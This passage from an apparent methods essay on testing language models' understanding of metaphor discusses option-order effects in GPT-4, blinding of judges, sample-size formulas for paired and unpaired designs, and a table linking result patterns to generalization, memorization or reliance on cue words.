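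If the test is multiple-choice, the order of the options matters. Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 to pick which of two stories was analogous to a third, using 18 problems. It got all 18 right when the correct story came first but only 13 when it came second, while people scored 78% either way. The correct stories also tended to resemble the story they had to match sentence by sentence. When Lewis and Mitchell rewrote them to remove this resemblance, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%. GPT-4 and people had probably both been getting some help from the wording, but with only 18 stories, GPT-4's larger drop could easily be due to chance.

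The people judging written interpretations shouldn't know which ones came from a model. Even with the names hidden, the style can make judges suspect an AI, as happened to Woon while grading GPT-4's accounts of poems. An editor could cut all the interpretations to a similar length and put them into plain language. Attaching a few good interpretations to the wrong metaphors would show whether the judges are rewarding fluency.

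The people in the comparison group need a reason to try. Lewis and Mitchell paid their participants and included two attention checks, warning that anyone who failed them would not be paid. Doing the same would reduce blank answers, which were a weakness of the Serbian study.

### How many metaphors?

Suppose a model correctly interprets 90% of one group of metaphors and 85% of another, for instance conventional and novel ones. A standard approximation for the number needed in each group is

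n = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

where p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two accuracies. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With these accuracies,

n = 7.84 × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05<sup>2</sup> ≈ 680

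The test would therefore need about 1,360 metaphors in total.

Using the same metaphors with and without exposure lowers the number. Much of the variation in the first design comes from some metaphors being harder than others, and that cancels out when each metaphor is compared with itself. Only the metaphors on which the two copies differ then matter. Let b be the share that the model gets right only with exposure, and c the share it gets right only without. Then

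n = 7.84 × [b + c − (b − c)<sup>2</sup>] / (b − c)<sup>2</sup>

If exposure raises accuracy from 85% to 90%, b − c is 0.05. With b at 7% and c at 2%, the formula gives about 275 metaphors in total, a fifth of the number needed with separate groups. The reduction depends on how consistent the model is. If its two answers to a metaphor were unrelated, the formula would give about 680, half the number needed with separate groups.

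A test needs many metaphors, even if it collects many answers to each one. Singh collected 16 answers from each model to every version of a task, but treated each task as a single unit when calculating the margin of error. Similarly, ten metaphors about sharks should count as somewhat fewer than ten independent items, because they share a subject.

Altered-fact tests can be much smaller, because a model that relies on stored associations should do far worse on them. The first formula gives about 30 items per group for telling 90% from 60%. The items are also easy to write, since a passage can make a dull metaphor clear. Measuring small differences on metaphors that are apt on their own takes more work.

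### What different results would support

The rows of this table are not exclusive, and a model could produce several of these patterns at once.

| Result | What it would support | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| High scores on private, apt metaphors, with little gain from exposure | Generalization to new wording, and perhaps to new pairings of source and target | The model may have applied an old mapping or combined word associations; near 100%, exposure has no room to help |
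| Low scores without exposure and high scores with it | Memorization | A larger model might not need the exposure |
| High scores without exposure and higher ones with it | Both generalization and memorization | Exposure just before a test may have a larger effect than exposure in ordinary training |
| Explanations of related metaphors help more than explanations of unrelated ones | Use of a shared conceptual mapping | The related explanations may contain words from the right answer |
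| The usual meaning of "shark" in the island passage, despite correct answers about the island's sharks | Reliance on stored associations | The model may think that the islanders use the word in its usual sense |
| "Timid" for both the islander and the visitor | Reliance on cue words in the passage | The model may have overlooked who was speaking |
| Correct answers about brellicks, but the same answer when the roles are swapped | Association between the words of the passage, without their relations | The swapped version may be less apt |
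| Correct answers for both versions, and for what the flood stands for | Use of relations that the model learned only from the passage | The model may already know many stories about rescuers |
| Wrong answers to literal questions about the passage | Nothing about metaphor | The model may have rejected the facts or misread them |
| Confident interpretations of meaningless sentences | A habit of supplying meanings, which makes high scores elsewhere less convincing | People may find a meaning in some of them too |
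| Low scores from people as well as from the model | Unclear or inapt items | The people may not have tried hard |
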